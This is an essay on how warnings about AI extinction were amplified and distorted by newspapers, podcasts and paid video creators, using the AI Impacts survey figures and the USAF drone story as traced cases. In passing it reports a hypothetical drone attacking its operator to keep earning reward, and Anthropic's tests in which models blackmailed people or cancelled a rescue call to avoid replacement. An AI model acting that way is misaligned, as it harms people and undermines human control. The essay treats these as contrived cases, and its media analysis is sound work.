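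A famous source can also get a claim into print that an unknown researcher could not. Stuff (2023), a South African technology site, began an article about AI risk by saying that when the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes about something, "it is as if the world's conscience is speaking". Pictures and design can add alarm without adding facts. In June 2023 *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover and highlighted the letters A and I in the last word.

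None of this necessarily makes a report false. Errors are more likely when someone shortens a claim and leaves out its conditions, such as who was asked, what they were asked and what they had to assume. This happened to one survey figure several times in a few weeks.

### How a survey became a plane crash

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, emailed roughly 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 of them replied, some only in part, a response rate of 17 per cent.

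AI Impacts asked about extinction in three ways and gave each respondent a random selection of its questions. One group estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. A second group got almost the same question, but about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing those outcomes. Their median was 10 per cent.

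The two medians are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or to a tendency to find more specific stories more believable.

More people received the third question. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 14 per cent. A quarter of respondents gave it no chance, while 48 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent.

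#### The essay

On 24 March 2023 the *New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that had campaigned against the harms of social media. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) began by asking readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it think there is a 10 per cent chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They then wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had been asked about future risk, and that half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems at 10 per cent or more.

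The essay kept the phrase about disempowerment, which later versions dropped, but it wrongly described the respondents as top academics and company researchers. AI Impacts had written to people who had published at two conferences, and some of those who answered were students.

The essay also joined the wording of one question to the answer to another. The phrase "from future A.I. systems" is closest to the first question, but at least half the people who answered that one gave 5 per cent or less. The 10 per cent came from the question about losing control. (The third question would have supported "nearly half", though only on the assumption that machines will outperform people at everything.)

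#### The talk and the headlines

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin also used the figure in their presentation "The AI Dilemma". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris recalled that they had interviewed 100 leading people in AI in January 2023, turned the material into a talk and given it in New York, Washington and San Francisco. When he posted the video on 13 April, he asked his followers to share it widely. His thread promoting the video included a picture of a crashed plane. In a critical Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Weiss-Blatt found that the presentation mentioned the survey three times.

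BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quoted a line from the talk correctly, but its headline omitted the 10 per cent figure. According to Sundin in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute included the percentage when writing in *Time* but omitted any mention of disempowerment.

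| Version | Whose opinion | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, question on losing control | Half of the 162 people who answered | At least 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, through failure to control AI |
| *New York Times* essay | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | At least 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| "The AI Dilemma" | Half of AI researchers | At least 10% | Extinction, through failure to control AI |
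| Tegmark in *Time* | Half of AI researchers | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Harris on Twitter | "50%" | 10% | "EVERYONE DIES" |
| BroBible headline | Half of AI researchers | None given | Extinction |

The last version is the least informative. Someone who gives extinction a one in ten chance thinks it probably won't happen, but a reader of that headline might suppose that half the field expects extinction.

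Not every retelling was worse than the one before. In a television interview with Harris and Raskin, transcribed as *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, the presenter Lester Holt reported that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This was a fair summary of the third question, except that it left out the question's assumption. Years later, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, committed campaigners who both expect AI to kill everyone, also gave the 48 per cent figure with the original phrase about extremely bad outcomes, and so described the result more carefully than an essay in the *New York Times* had.

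The *Times* essay was one of several articles that spread the figure. By May 2023 AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations of its survey, five of them in the *New York Times*. Fortune (2023) ran a story about the essay on the day it appeared, and Stuff repeated both the survey figure and the plane analogy three weeks later. A reader of several of these articles could easily have concluded that several newspapers had each consulted AI researchers, although all of them were repeating the same survey answers.

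#### The critics' version

Weiss-Blatt said the claim about half of researchers was false. In the published data, she counted 149 answers to the first question and 162 to the second. She also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who found that only 81 people had put the risk in the second question at 10 per cent or more. Sundin divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited and concluded that the second question had a response rate of 4 per cent.

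That division is a mistake, because most respondents never saw the question. Katja Grace, who led the survey, made this point in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly discusses the larger survey of 2023. The researchers assign questions at random, so the people who answer each one are a fair sample of everyone who took part. Few people skip a question, and in 2023 an average of 96 per cent of those who saw one answered it. With 162 answers, random error would be about eight percentage points either way, so "half" is imprecise but not false.

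The 17 per cent who replied might still differ from the 83 per cent who did not. Grace's best evidence against a large bias also comes from 2023. The invitation that year did not mention risk, and people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. IFLScience reported that between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question, gave at least roughly a 10 per cent chance to outcomes of this kind, so "half" was near the top of the range.

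Both sides misdescribed the survey's respondents, who were authors of papers. The Yudkowsky and Soares site (If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*) and Weiss-Blatt both call them conference "attendees". IFLScience called the 5 per cent median a mean. In 2022 the mean for an extremely bad outcome was nearly three times the median, so confusing the two can make researchers seem less worried than they are.

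Grace was more cautious about the numbers than most people who used them. She wrote that there was little reason to think such forecasts were highly reliable, and that they should be treated as rough estimates. She thought they were mainly useful for disproving the assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried, which does not require the plane comparison or a median of 10 per cent.

The plane comparison is also flawed, because passengers die in a crash, whereas some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. Sundin objected that nobody yet knew how to build the kind of AI in question, so it was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) had a better version of the comparison, in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before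 take-off that the *next generation* of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios also explained that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Readers who know 10 per cent mainly from weather forecasts or medicine will naturally take it for a firmer estimate.

### The drone that killed nobody

With the survey, newspapers had a sound source and described it badly. Two months later they had the opposite problem.

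The Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, with almost 70 speakers. One of them, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force. The society's long online report, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, gave his talk a few paragraphs between items on procurement and nuclear deterrence. He described a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a person's permission to fire. When the operator refused, the drone attacked the operator because the refusal kept it from earning points. "We were training it in simulation," the report quotes him as saying. After the trainers taught it that killing the operator was bad, he said, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

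The society had already made the story more dramatic. Its heading was "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. In a caption under an Air Force picture, the society asked whether such a drone could turn on its creators. The heading gave journalists who saw it a link to human extinction, which had little to do with what Hamilton described.

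*Vice* published its story on the evening of Thursday 1 June under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". Channel 4 later checked the story and found that *Vice*'s article had drawn tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Insider used a milder headline, in which the drone "tried to attack" its operator. Fox News wrote that the drone had taken out a "control tower", a term that suggests an airport.

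The next day, an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said that the service had run no such simulation. "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation," she said, according to Navy Times (2023). Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. But he maintained that the outcome was plausible even without a test. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to".

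As a thought experiment, the story illustrates the real problem that a machine rewarded for one thing may do something terrible to get more of it. But somebody invented the drone's behaviour to make that point. A simulation would have been evidence that a system had actually behaved this way, and readers of the first headlines reasonably thought they had such evidence.

Apart from details like the tower, the newsrooms accurately relayed what the society had published. The error came from Hamilton, or from the society's account of his talk. Like the Tennessee newspapers that printed the students' invented press release, the newsrooms needed to check the story before publishing it, in this case by ringing the Air Force. Stefanek's denial to Insider came only after several prominent outlets had run the story, according to Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation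 that ‘killed’ operator* (2023). That report credits the *Guardian*, so some readers received Stefanek's denial third-hand.

*Vice* changed its headline to "USAF Official Says He ‘Misspoke’ About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test" (Dillard, 2023, *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*). The new headline was accurate, but a hurried reader could still think a drone had killed its operator in a test. People kept sharing the original story on Instagram after the denial, including in a post with the words "Literally, Skynet", which Dunya News reported in *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical*. A few weeks later, Sandboxx judged in *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* that most people had ignored the correction.

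That would fit an older pattern. Craig Silverman studied more than 1,500 news articles about over 100 online rumours and concluded in the Columbia Journalism Review that news websites put far more effort into spreading doubtful claims than into checking them. But fact-checkers took up the drone story within days, and nobody in these accounts counted how many readers saw each version.

### What researchers found when they counted articles

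The two traced examples show how a message can change, but only a large sample of articles can show whether such changes are typical. Some early counts suggest that coverage of AI was gloomy. Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which 13 per cent were about positive uses of AI. The other 87 per cent were not necessarily about doom, since they would have included headlines about new products or pupils cheating. She also cites a Columbia University study from May 2023, which found that journalists had swung between utopian and dystopian extremes.

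*How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) made the most detailed count, using the social amplification framework. Kim and Jung collected 56,468 South Korean news articles that mentioned generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). The articles came from 115 outlets and appeared on Naver, the country's largest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. The researchers also collected the ten comments on each article with the most likes after subtracting dislikes, and treated the news media and the commenters as two amplification stations.

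A language model sorted 46,662 of the comments and about 1.8 million sentences from the articles into topics. The largest topics in the articles were companies' use of AI, robots, new business products, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company profits, and investing in shares. The largest in the comments were short selling, smartphones, internet companies, game regulation, cryptocurrency losses, and self-driving cars.

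Kim and Jung then compared the topics with 22 risks that earlier researchers had listed. They turned each risk's description and each topic into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

$A$ stands for the risk and $B$ for the topic. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

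| Rank | News articles | Readers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage of information (0.482) |

They concluded that the public's priorities clearly differed from the media's. Readers worried more about jobs, for example, while journalists gave more weight to cybersecurity. They also concluded that the news had only limited power to amplify risks.

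The scores don't support a very sharp divergence. Three of the five risks appear in both columns. Kim and Jung write that a similarity score is usually meaningful only at 0.5 or above, and the two risks that appear only in the commenters' top five score below that. The topics also overlap, since short selling of Samsung shares and news coverage of Samsung's profits concern much the same thing. The six largest news topics cover only about 12 per cent of the sentences.

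Kim and Jung also acknowledge as a limitation that commenters were reacting to articles journalists had already chosen. This should have made journalists' and commenters' agendas look more alike than they are. If a real difference remains, it is evidence against the simple idea that people worry about whatever newspapers tell them to.

None of the study's 22 risks is human extinction. The model grouped one commenter's prediction of a world like *The Terminator*, in which machines keep people as servants, with sentences about cryptocurrency losses. The study therefore can't show how often extinction appeared beside other harms. It also can't show whom reporters quoted, because the model grouped sentences by meaning. It does show that a very large body of coverage was mostly about business. Searching for "generative AI" probably favoured such articles, since a report on human extinction might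 mention only "AI", but the finding still helps correct the impression that newspapers wrote about little except the end of the world.

### How newsrooms weaken a warning

News organisations can weaken a message simply by neglecting it, and this is hard to notice. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* exists to cover threats to civilisation, but in 2020 its editor, John Mecklin, estimated that about 40 per cent of its attention went to nuclear weapons and 40 per cent to climate change, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. AI shared the rest with other disruptive technologies, which he saw mainly as making the first two threats worse. If a magazine devoted to such threats gave AI so little coverage, general newspapers had little reason to give it more.

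When a warning is too prominent to ignore, a reporter can treat it as a sales pitch. After the Center for AI Safety published its sentence about extinction in May 2023, Popular Science ran the headline "Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype". The photo caption listed present harms, including exploited labour, stolen data and energy use. But below the headline, the magazine wrote that AI's leading minds had proclaimed an "extinction crisis", in quotation marks. The signatories had written about a *risk* of extinction, not a crisis. The magazine made their claim stronger and then cast doubt on the stronger version, which is easier to doubt.

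Film references can have the same double effect. Weiss-Blatt criticises as alarmist a headline in which "Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator". It probably did alarm some people, but others will have laughed it off, and they may have been slower to take the subject seriously when a scientist raised it. Such headlines make it easier to understand Hinton's complaint that people dismissed the danger as science fiction.

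Reporters often quote one expert on each side, which misleads readers if nearly all experts agree, as they do about the human causes of climate change. Experts have no such agreement about extinction from AI, but the 2022 survey suggests that quoting two opposites can still misrepresent their views. About a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, nearly half gave it at least 10 per cent, and roughly a quarter fell in between. An article that quotes only somebody who expects the end of the world and somebody who finds the idea absurd leaves out most of these people, including many who are worried but far from certain. Weiss-Blatt, who thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated, similarly complains that readers get only utopia or apocalypse.

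The headline of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* overstates a fair criticism. Part of the article's argument is that asking people for the probability of extinction suggests that extinction is worth considering. That is a reasonable worry, particularly when small changes of wording moved the median from 5 to 10 per cent. But nobody can tell whether a survey exaggerates a risk without knowing the risk, so the headline has the same fault as one that treats 10 per cent as a measurement.

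### Who pays for AI journalism?

Weiss-Blatt mainly accuses reporters of quoting warnings without telling readers who is behind them. She wants journalists to mention effective altruism and the rationalist movement, a related community that formed around online forums about clear thinking. She also wants them to mention the donors who have supported groups concerned with extinction. She names Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried among these donors.

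The survey is a good test of her complaint. In Techdirt she listed the supporters of AI Impacts, which include Open Philanthropy and a fund linked to Tallinn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, handled AI Impacts' money. Before it collapsed, Bankman-Fried's fund had pledged up to $250,000 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts disclosed the pledge on its own page, but Harari and colleagues mentioned none of these connections in the *New York Times*.

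Grace answered that such work was easy to fund, so she had no need to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The first point is not very reassuring, since the work may be easy to fund because the donors already care about the result, but the second is better. It also helps that AI Impacts published its questions and anonymised data, which let its critics count the answers. Knowing who paid gave them a reason to check the survey, but was not enough to establish whether it was biased.

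Donors also pay for some of the reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds fellowships for early-career reporters, many of whom work in established newsrooms. Open Philanthropy, which also pays for research on the dangers of AI, has been one of its donors. The obvious objection is that a foundation that wants the public to worry about AI is helping to pay people who write about it. The usual reply is that donors never see the articles in advance and that the newsroom's editors decide what to publish.

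That answer deals with only one kind of influence. A donor who never changes a word can still affect the news by paying for another reporter on a subject, who will produce more stories. In the 1988 framework, Kasperson and colleagues counted the volume of information among the things that make people respond more strongly, even if every article is accurate. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desk could show whether the fellows also write differently. A note under each fellow's article naming the donors would cost a newsroom almost nothing and would reach readers who will never look up a fellowship's website.

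## How did podcasts, video creators and platforms carry the message?

A newspaper usually quotes an expert in a sentence or two, while a podcast host may interview the same person for three hours. By 2026 campaign groups were also paying video creators to cover AI, much as donors were already paying for some newspaper reporters. Much of this material reached people through YouTube, TikTok or X, where ranking software selects what each user sees.

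### Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bankless

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had worked on the dangers of AI for 20 years when he appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless in February 2023. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to discuss ChatGPT and then how AI might affect cryptocurrency. Yudkowsky told them that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and they dropped the second topic because it no longer seemed to matter.

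Bankless' *Full Transcript* contains many qualifications that a headline would leave out. Yudkowsky said the danger from ChatGPT itself was "Zero", because it was not clever enough to do anything really wrong. He said his view was not the consensus. He didn't know when the disaster would come, and said it might be three years away or 15, though he doubted it would be 50. In the scenario he described, an AI could email instructions to a laboratory that makes proteins, pay somebody to mix the proteins, and so build microscopic machines that multiply until everyone falls dead in the same second. When the hosts asked whom to interview next, he named people who disagreed with him, including the researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson.

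Yudkowsky could also correct the hosts during the conversation. When Hoffman suggested that AI might enslave people, Yudkowsky told him it would not. Adams asked why an AI would hate us, and Yudkowsky answered that it would neither hate nor love us, but could use our atoms for something else. In the laboratory chains that Moussaïd and colleagues studied, most participants never met the person who had read the original articles, so that person could not correct them.

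The hosts still made the message more dramatic. They called the episode "We're All Gonna Die" and warned listeners to skip it unless they were ready for an existential crisis. Adams compared Yudkowsky to a doctor delivering a terminal diagnosis, and Hoffman compared the situation to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people ignore a comet heading for Earth. They ended by directing listeners to MIRI and mentioned that Vitalik Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's largest donor, had given MIRI money. Bankless later sold the episode as a digital collectible and promised MIRI 10 per cent of the proceeds on the sales page, Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die*.

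#### What the hosts could not challenge

Adams admitted that he wanted to refute some of what he had heard but did not know enough to disagree. He and Hoffman did not challenge, for example, a comparison with evolution on which much of Yudkowsky's case depends.

Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, in effect training people for that one goal. People instead came to want things that used to lead to it, such as sex and sweet food, and inventions like condoms and ice cream let them have those things without the benefit to their genes. AI companies train their models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its results. Yudkowsky expects a similar outcome, in which a model does well in training but wants something else, and pursues it once it is clever enough to have new options.

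The AI researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He argued that evolution could shape how people's brains learn and what they find rewarding, but could not act directly on what they want, and that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to value. Gradient descent, he said, acts directly on a model's values, and the model will presumably have some idea of human values during training. Pope drew a much simpler lesson from the ice cream example: developers should not reward an AI for doing bad things. He admitted that this is difficult, partly because developers often do not know exactly how their reward systems behave.

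Pope's reply shows what a specialist could have asked, though it does not settle the matter. Listeners who hear no serious objection to a long argument may reasonably but wrongly conclude that none exists. Bankless partly corrected this by inviting Hanson, whom Yudkowsky had suggested, for an episode called *We're Not Going to Die*.

Other hosts argued back from the start. Dwarkesh Patel spent four hours proposing reasons to Yudkowsky why AI might not kill everyone. In the description of the episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why AI Will Kill Us*, Patel conceded that Yudkowsky "explained why I was wrong", but he also directed listeners to a section of more than an hour on why he still thought doom unlikely.

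#### How much of a long interview people hear

Yudkowsky's interview with Lex Fridman appeared on 30 March 2023 and lasted well over three hours. Glasp's *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* (2023), a summary of the video, reports 1.8 million YouTube views. A copy of the Bankless video's page shows 294,537 views (Bankless, 2023). The two counts may come from different dates, and neither includes people who listened to audio-only versions.

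A view also does not mean that someone watched the whole interview. One creator of AI videos reported that people watched an average of only 12 per cent of his most popular podcasts. At that rate, the average viewer of the Fridman interview would have left after about 24 minutes. The timestamps in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* show that the two men were still discussing GPT-4 at that point and did not reach "How AGI may kill us" for another 70 minutes. Fridman's audience may have watched for longer. But viewers who leave a long interview early can miss its qualifications, and Yudkowsky named his critics near the end of the Bankless episode.

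### The article in *Time*

The day before the Fridman interview appeared, *Time* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article about the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Yudkowsky explained that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down large AI training runs completely, and he wanted allied nuclear powers to be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to prevent such runs.

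Five weeks before he called for a worldwide ban in *Time*, he told Bankless that anyone who hoped for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. He already thought that survival might require such a ban, but could not see how countries would ever agree to one.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had effects that a podcast about cryptocurrency was unlikely to have. A commenter on a copy posted to the EA Forum reported that the article had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the movement wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. That commenter ignored the main argument and focused on the most frightening policy, but a careless journalist can't be blamed for this, because Yudkowsky had put the policy in the article himself.

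On Bankless, Yudkowsky barely met the tests for an availability entrepreneur. He said that he had no concrete hope, that he had time for podcasts because he was on a sabbatical, and that he expected the interview to do more harm than good. He clearly met the tests in *Time*, where he chose his own words and demanded action. By the time of the Patel interview, a supporter's post titled *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast* described his appearances as "a real media blitz tour".

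### A book with its argument in the title

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The title states their conclusion in six words, so people can repeat it without opening the book. Soares used the title twice in one answer on Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

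Soares's full claim was narrower than the title, which keeps the "if" but omits his conditions about methods and timing. When Greenberg asked whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares answered that it would if people built it with anything like modern methods and their present understanding, and that building it "anytime soon would be a death sentence".

Greenberg was a more demanding host than Adams or Hoffman. He pointed out that developers controlled GPT-5 much better than GPT-3, and asked whether that was a reason for hope. Soares replied that a system can be so complicated that nobody can see why it doesn't work. Greenberg asked again and got a much better answer. Soares asked him to imagine watching early humans. If they truly valued reproduction, they would have more children as they grew cleverer. They would also do so if they valued only things that happened to lead to reproduction,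 at least until they invented birth control. Until then, an observer could not tell from their behaviour which they valued. Soares thinks AI's helpfulness doesn't show what it values for the same reason. He looks instead at strange failures, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can explain why they should not.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that bad behaviour by AI counts in favour of the book's conclusion, while good behaviour counts for very little against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Given the book's title, they had expected it to be full of evidence, but they found vague theoretical arguments illustrated by long parables and analogies. They have an interest in the question, since critics say their own work is helping to destroy the world. Parables are much easier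 to retell on a podcast than technical results, which makes them useful for spreading a belief, whether or not the belief is correct.

### Paying people who already have an audience

For about a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. By the spring of 2026, some campaigners were trying to reach the wider public. The *Washington Post* described their effort that April in a story that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also carried, under the title *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

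The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week programme for people who make online videos. Some of the fellows had previously covered romance novels or climate change. According to an advertisement for the programme, the organisers paid for flights, housing, meals and production, and gave the fellows a stipend. In return, 60 per cent of what the fellows published during the eight weeks had to be about AI's effects on society.

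This rule set the subject and left the conclusion open. A video about automation at work counted as much as one about catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI in relation to jobs. The rule still increased the amount of material about AI.

In Frame Fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the programme's founder reports that it chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants and that they produced over 260 pieces with an estimated seven million views. That is an average of about 27,000 views per piece, though a few successful videos may account for most of the total. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups that included the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence. The prospect of such work could influence these creators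 even if nobody gives them a script.

FLI also started a digital media accelerator in 2025, which had funded 30 projects by the time of the *Post*'s story. According to the application form, the accelerator planned to spend $100,000 a month, which over a year would be about a fifth of what FLI spent on media and outreach in 2025.

ControlAI's figures show why campaigners pay creators instead of only making their own videos. The videos on its YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel received 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's popular science programme SciShow, which ControlAI also sponsored, received 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told the *Post* that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators.

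*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Gabriel Alfour, 2026) describes ControlAI's method as a pipeline that begins with getting people's attention, using advertisements for the public and unsolicited emails for politicians. ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them had supported its campaign. Alfour does not separate the effect of the advertisements from that of the meetings, but the meetings seem more likely to have won the lawmakers' support.

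According to ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, top experts say AI poses "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". Like the headline of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release, this wording turns a statement about priorities into one about the size of the risk.

Some campaigners now appear on screen themselves. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. He decided that the field had plenty of research but too few people to explain it. He features prominently in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI. The trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April 2026. Ladish told the fellows in Berkeley that strangers don't understand terms such as "recursive self-improvement", but become curious when he tells them, "I think we might all die."

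### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, told the same audience how he had rescued a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Very few people watched the video at first. Spartz had found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that seemed to justify a stronger word, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". By his account, the video then reached 10 million views, more than the estimated total for Frame's entire first group of fellows.

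The detail probably came from a second scenario in Anthropic's 2025 report on what it calls agentic misalignment. In it, an executive who planned to replace the AI was stuck in a server room without enough oxygen, and the AI could cancel the emergency call that would have saved him. Most of the models Anthropic tested cancelled the call in at least some versions of the scenario, which the company called contrived.

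The blackmail test was artificial too. Anthropic's model resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, but only after the researchers had deliberately removed its acceptable options, according to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The rate was zero under ordinary conditions, and nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. The article complains that headlines and short videos repeated the 96 per cent figure without the conditions.

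Spartz took the murder from deep inside a paper and put it in the video's title. The executive was fictional and nobody died. People who watched the video could find out what the experiment involved, but the many who scrolled past saw only the title and may have come away with the stronger claim and none of the explanation.

Spartz has since moved from AI industry news towards stories, including some about how a superhuman AI might take over the world. He told the fellows that such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". They also provide a disaster to picture for people who rely on the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

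### How ranking selects a version

Spartz chose the new title, but YouTube's software had to show the video to millions of people. Three Google engineers described an earlier version of that software in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). They wrote that YouTube generally ranked videos by how long it expected a user to watch each one if it appeared on the screen. In simplified form:

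$$\text{expected minutes per showing} = P(\text{click}) \times \text{average minutes watched after a click}$$

Suppose YouTube shows a video with "blackmail" in the title to 1,000 people, and 40 of them click and watch for six minutes on average, or 240 minutes in total. If the same video has "murder" in the title and 80 people click and also watch for six minutes on average, the total is 480 minutes, so the software will favour that title. If those 80 feel cheated and leave after two minutes, the total is only 160 minutes and the "blackmail" title does better. YouTube's engineers chose watch time over clicks because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish. Ranking by watch time therefore works against titles that disappoint viewers, but not against frightening titles on gripping videos.

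No published figures confirm this explanation for Spartz's video. His account shows that the audience grew after he changed the title, but not how many people would have watched anyway, because no copy with the old title ran alongside it. He may also have changed the thumbnail, or other news may have made people more interested in the subject. YouTube has also revised its ranking many times since 2016.

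Better evidence comes from experiments on other subjects. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 22,000 randomised tests in which the website Upworthy had tried different headlines for the same story. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the rate of clicks by 2.3 per cent. Words expressing sadness also raised it, but words expressing fear slightly lowered it, which suggests that the most frightening headline does not always attract the most clicks.

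*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected for users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm, which ranked posts by the reactions they were likely to get, showed users more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, so ranking for engagement can show people more of something than they want.

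Neither study measured warnings about AI, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that ranking gives an advantage to versions with villains, victims and conflict. A warning about "murder" has more of all three than one about "misalignment". But ControlAI's own channel is evidence against the simplest form of this inference. Its message is alarming, yet its videos attracted almost nobody until it paid creators with large audiences. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, by contrast, had over 110 million views on X by the time Axios reported on it.

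Advertising can also distort view counts. The creator who gave the 12 per cent figure pointed out that some podcasts about AI safety buy it to attract more views. He suggested comparing likes with views, because a video with 20,000 views and only 50 likes probably got much of its audience through advertising. In such cases, a high view count reflects a large budget rather than how many people passed the message on.

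### Education or covert persuasion?

Frame's organisers describe their work as education. When they announced their second group of fellows, who began in September 2026, they wrote in Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* that they wanted credible communicators who could "educate people about relevant AI topics". They publish who takes part, and much of what the fellows make concerns ordinary questions about work. People who believe that a technology might kill everyone can also be expected to tell the public as well as politicians.

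In November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that public distrust of AI was the product of a billion-dollar plot by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). The organisers of programmes for creators advertise for applicants and give interviews to the *Washington Post*, so "plot" is a poor description of their work. But their own documents make it hard to call that work education alone. Mox's early proposal, *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, presented the fellowship as a chance for "attention arbitrage", because each dollar bought about 120 minutes of viewing. Frame has since offered to place fellows inside AI safety organisations to "amplify" their messages.

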